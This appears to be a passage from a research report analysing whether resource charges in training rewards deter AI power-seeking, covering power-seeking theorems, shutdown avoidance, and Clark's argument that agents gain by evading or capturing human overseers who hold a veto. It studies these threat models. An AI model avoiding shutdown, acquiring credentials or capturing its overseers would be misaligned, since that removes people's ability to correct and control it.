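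*RetroAgent* (2026) uses a much weaker charge. It trains a model to plan chemical syntheses by working back from a target molecule to available ingredients. A complete route receives a reward of 1.0 minus penalties, and a genuine but unsuccessful search receives −1.0. The first 20 units of search budget carry no penalty. Each further unit subtracts 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3, and a second penalty of the same form applies to long routes. The penalty for one unit is therefore at most 1% of the difference between success and failure, and the whole budget penalty is at most 15%.

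This charge applies only to complete routes, so it is even weaker on hard problems. If the probability of success is p and the budget penalty is δ, the expected reward is p(2 − δ) − 1, ignoring the other penalties. The table, calculated for this report, shows how much the probability of success must rise to make it worthwhile to go from 20 units to 35, where the penalty reaches its maximum.

| Probability of success with 20 units | Needed with 35 units, charging successes only | Needed with 35 units, charging failures too |
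|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% |

The budget penalty stops growing beyond 35 units, so an agent that expects to use that many has no reason to avoid using another.

### Charges that vary with difficulty or use

Other methods also depart from a fixed charge per unit. The token-based reward in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) is 1 minus a small amount per token for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, whatever the wrong answer's length. On questions that the model can answer only by searching, *SAAS* (2026) charges only for searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt.

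Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the charge depend on difficulty. They multiply an attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls),

where d is the share of attempts at the same question that failed, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, extra calls can remove at most 75% of the reward. If only 2 succeed, they can remove at most 12.5%. Since the deduction is a percentage, doubling the rewards doubles it as well. Higher stakes therefore don't make extra calls more worthwhile, as they would under a fixed charge.

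For the coding agent in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the charge per unit falls as use rises. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The next small unit costs about (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the first unit costs 0.83 and the hundredth 0.10 (worked out here). The aim is to let the agent work for longer on hard tasks, but a falling price also makes large holdings cheaper per unit than small ones.

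Some rewards even increase with resource use. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) subtracts an amount proportional to length from the reward on questions where shorter reasoning is more accurate, and adds the same amount on questions where longer reasoning is more accurate. *AgentMath* (2025) gives correct answers a bonus for using tools.

#### How a small charge can have a large effect

The ratio of charge to reward can understate a charge's influence on training. Zhou and colleagues, like several of the others, use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its reward minus the average for all the attempts, divided by their standard deviation.

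Suppose four attempts all succeed, two with one tool call and two with three. At a charge of 0.01 per call, their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the short attempts score +1 and the long ones −1. A charge of 0.1 gives the same scores (calculated for this report). When every attempt succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the charge, and the division cancels out its size, so here too an arbitrarily small charge decides a tie.

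*TAR* (2026) accordingly notes that lowering the penalty under GRPO doesn't separate helpful searches from redundant ones. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure in models that answer questions about live video. A model can often guess the answer from a few blurry frames, so a charge on tools makes guessing earn a higher reward on many questions. Training then suppresses tool use altogether, including on questions that need it.

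The charges clearly affect behavior during training. Without any charge, *TAR* reports, agents learn to search on nearly every query.

#### What a charge per call leaves out

A charge on tool calls covers only one kind of acquisition. For example, a coding agent might be charged 0.01 for every call, whether it reads a file or copies a password that opens a hundred other machines. It is charged nothing for keeping the password. In the terms used earlier, the password carries a tiny entry fee and no holding charge, so the fee has no effect on an agent that maximises average reward.

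The same applies to money, permissions and copies of the agent that run elsewhere, unless the designers charge for them separately. A per-token charge comes closer to a charge on staying active if the agent must keep producing tokens while it runs. But it makes shutdown relatively more attractive only if the agent counts the tokens it would save by being off.

### From the training reward to the model's goals

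The results with resource charges describe an agent that values task reward minus the charge. Training a model on that difference doesn't guarantee that the model will value it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote citing Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward is used to update a network during training, but the resulting network need not be trying to obtain reward, particularly in situations unlike its training.

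A model trained with a charge might weigh the charge for each call against the call's benefit, or it might have learned a habit of answering briefly that it drops when a task looks important. These two models could behave identically in training.

Even a model that does weigh charges against rewards may have learned a different charge from the one its designers set. For example, if the training charge is 0.1 and every call in training raises the expected task reward by either 0 or 0.5, the best policy makes only the useful calls. A model with any internal charge between 0 and 0.5 would make the same calls, so the training data can't show which charge it learned. The difference matters when the model chooses between one free outcome and two outcomes that carry its internal charge at every step, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The larger set is better with probability 0.62 if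 the internal charge is 0.05, and with probability 0.29 if it is 0.4 (worked out here).

#### Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to connect their theorems to training. Here the decision-maker is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers assign to the items, so they can't retarget it towards the other rooms. They probably can retarget Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce policies that keep options open.

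A charge can make a training process less retargetable by discouraging exploration. Suppose leaving the first room incurs a charge of 1 and finding a sword elsewhere gives a reward of 5. An agent that could reliably find the sword would gain 4 by leaving. But if only one early attempt in ten finds it, the average reward for leaving is 0.5, which is less than the charge, so training favours staying. At that success rate, the same is true for any item with a reward below 10, so swapping rewards within that range doesn't change the behaviour that training favours (this report's calculation). The video models that stopped using their tools may be a real example.

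A result of this kind depends on the agent being a poor explorer. Zhou and colleagues first trained their model on 800 demonstrations from a planner that knew where every object was. A model that starts with such skills doesn't have to incur charges to discover that an action can earn more reward than its charge takes away.

#### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, without assuming that the agent pursues its training reward. They call these functions the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level behave identically until someone moves the coin.

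Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a random member of this set. They then place it in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states it can keep returning to indefinitely. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of these states doesn't affect training behaviour, so the new goal is also in the set. With n such states and a high enough discount rate, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

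This model represents a goal as a list of rewards, one per state, and training constrains only the rewards of states the agent visited. A goal can therefore include the charge in all the training states and a different charge, or none, everywhere else. The permutations move any charges in the new states together with the rewards, so the n-to-one majority doesn't change (derived in this report). A training charge matters in a new situation only if the agent learned it as a general rule, such as "every tool call incurs a charge".

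In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Pac-Man collects the reward for death at every step. If the agent in their setting faces a holding charge of c, the charge has to outweigh an unlimited stream of rewards before the agent prefers shutdown. As γ approaches 1, the agent stays active whenever at least one available state has a task reward above c. If it can remain in any of n states and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1 − cⁿ (calculated for this report).

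| States where the agent can rest (n) | Break-even charge if shutdown pays once | Break-even charge if shutdown pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.409 |

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, but a charge can make them negative. If every task reward is below c, staying active gives a negative net reward at every step, and shutdown is always better for a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

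Turner has objected that real networks don't resemble random draws from the training-compatible set. One network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Most reward functions that fit this training would lead to neither the cheese nor the corner in a new maze, but the network tended to pursue both. By the same reasoning, a network rewarded during training for using few calls may well continue to do so. But that would be evidence of a habit, not of a fixed charge that the model applies to everything it could acquire.

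### Thorstad's objections

Dreamland, the large network of harmless states in David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that an orbit count can depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. This objection also weakens claims that a charge is effective. Suppose an agent can shut down for free or choose among three activities with a surcharge of 0.3, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Some activity is better than shutdown with probability 0.45. If the modeller divides each activity into ten variants with independent rewards, the probability rises to 0.67 (worked out here), so shutdown is no longer the more likely choice even though the charge is the same.

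As with Dreamland, the best reply is that variants the agent is certain to value equally should share one reward. That requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which we can't learn from the count alone. A surcharge above 0.5, the limit found earlier for uniform rewards, also avoids the problem.

Thorstad's objection to counting permutations also applies both to results that favor power-seeking and to results that favor shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing probably wouldn't have reversed these values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but doesn't make the person much more likely to have values that favor it. Likewise, if a charge makes shutdown best for five permutations out of six, a particular model may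 still have the sixth set of values.

This objection does not apply to part of the charged analysis, because that part needs no permutations. Whether a particular agent accepts a surcharge depends only on its own values. For the person in Thorstad's example, helping is worth 101 more than robbing, so they would still help if helping carried a charge of 5.

Thorstad also criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about designers, when the practical question is what happens given the choices designers will make. A charge is one such choice, so theorems that include one partly answer the criticism. They don't show that designers will charge for the resources that matter or that the model will learn the charge.

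Another objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control over people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that an agent could keep its options open without disempowering anyone, and cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A proof that most agents subject to a charge avoid shutdown would therefore not show that they try to take control. If a charge did make agents accept shutdown, they might still take other people's resources while they run.

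### Human override as a cost

Aaron Kingsley Clark's *The Veto Variable* uses a cost term to argue that the possibility of human override gives an agent a reason to weaken human control, whereas a resource charge makes it less attractive to keep options open. If people can revoke an agent's goal at any time, the agent can expect to achieve less of it. Clark calls this loss a goal-independent discount because it applies to almost any goal.

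The sign of the discount doesn't depend on the goal, but its size does. In a simplified version, the discount equals the probability of an override multiplied by the value the goal would lose. Suppose the probability is 5%, an override would lose everything, and the agent can remove the risk by using resources that carry a charge of 1. By this report's calculation, that is worthwhile if the goal is worth more than 20. Doubling the goal's value doubles the discount but leaves the charge at 1, so the charge deters only agents with little to lose from an override.

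Clark's argument doesn't count permutations, so Thorstad's objection to them doesn't apply. But it does require that the agent treat its goal as settled, that the goal not depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto, and that the agent see no value in being corrected. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer to people, under conditions taken from earlier work on off-switches. Clark also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

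Clark argues that an agent whose goal includes everyone's welfare has a strong reason not to harm humanity, but a much weaker reason not to control the few overseers who could intervene, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. Under Clark's assumptions, the overseers' loss of welfare deters the agent from capturing them only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that capture would recover. If capture would recover 1% of the goal, this report calculates that 80 million of eight billion people would have to be overseers.

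Clark concludes that alignment work should keep the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". The second half amounts to an extra charge for evading oversight. A charge on tokens or tool calls has this effect only if evasion uses many more of them than compliance does.

### Questions to ask about claims

Someone who says that a resource price removes power-seeking should be able to answer these questions:

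- Does the price cover the resource in question, including money, passwords and access to other machines, or only the calls used to obtain it?
- Does the agent pay once or for as long as it keeps the resource, and does the charge disappear after a failure or above a cap?
- How does the total compare with the differences in value between the outcomes the model cares about, which may be much larger than the differences in its training reward?
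- In situations unlike training, at what benefit does the model start paying for more resources? Testers could vary the benefit while holding the price fixed.

A claim that the theorems show a price cannot work raises different ones:

- Do the permutations hold the price fixed, or do they move it to other outcomes along with the task reward?
- Does the result concern average reward, under which one-off charges vanish, and does the model really have such a long horizon?
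- Could training plausibly have produced the permuted goals, and would those goals distinguish between all the outcomes in the count?
- Is the conclusion about avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or taking control from people?
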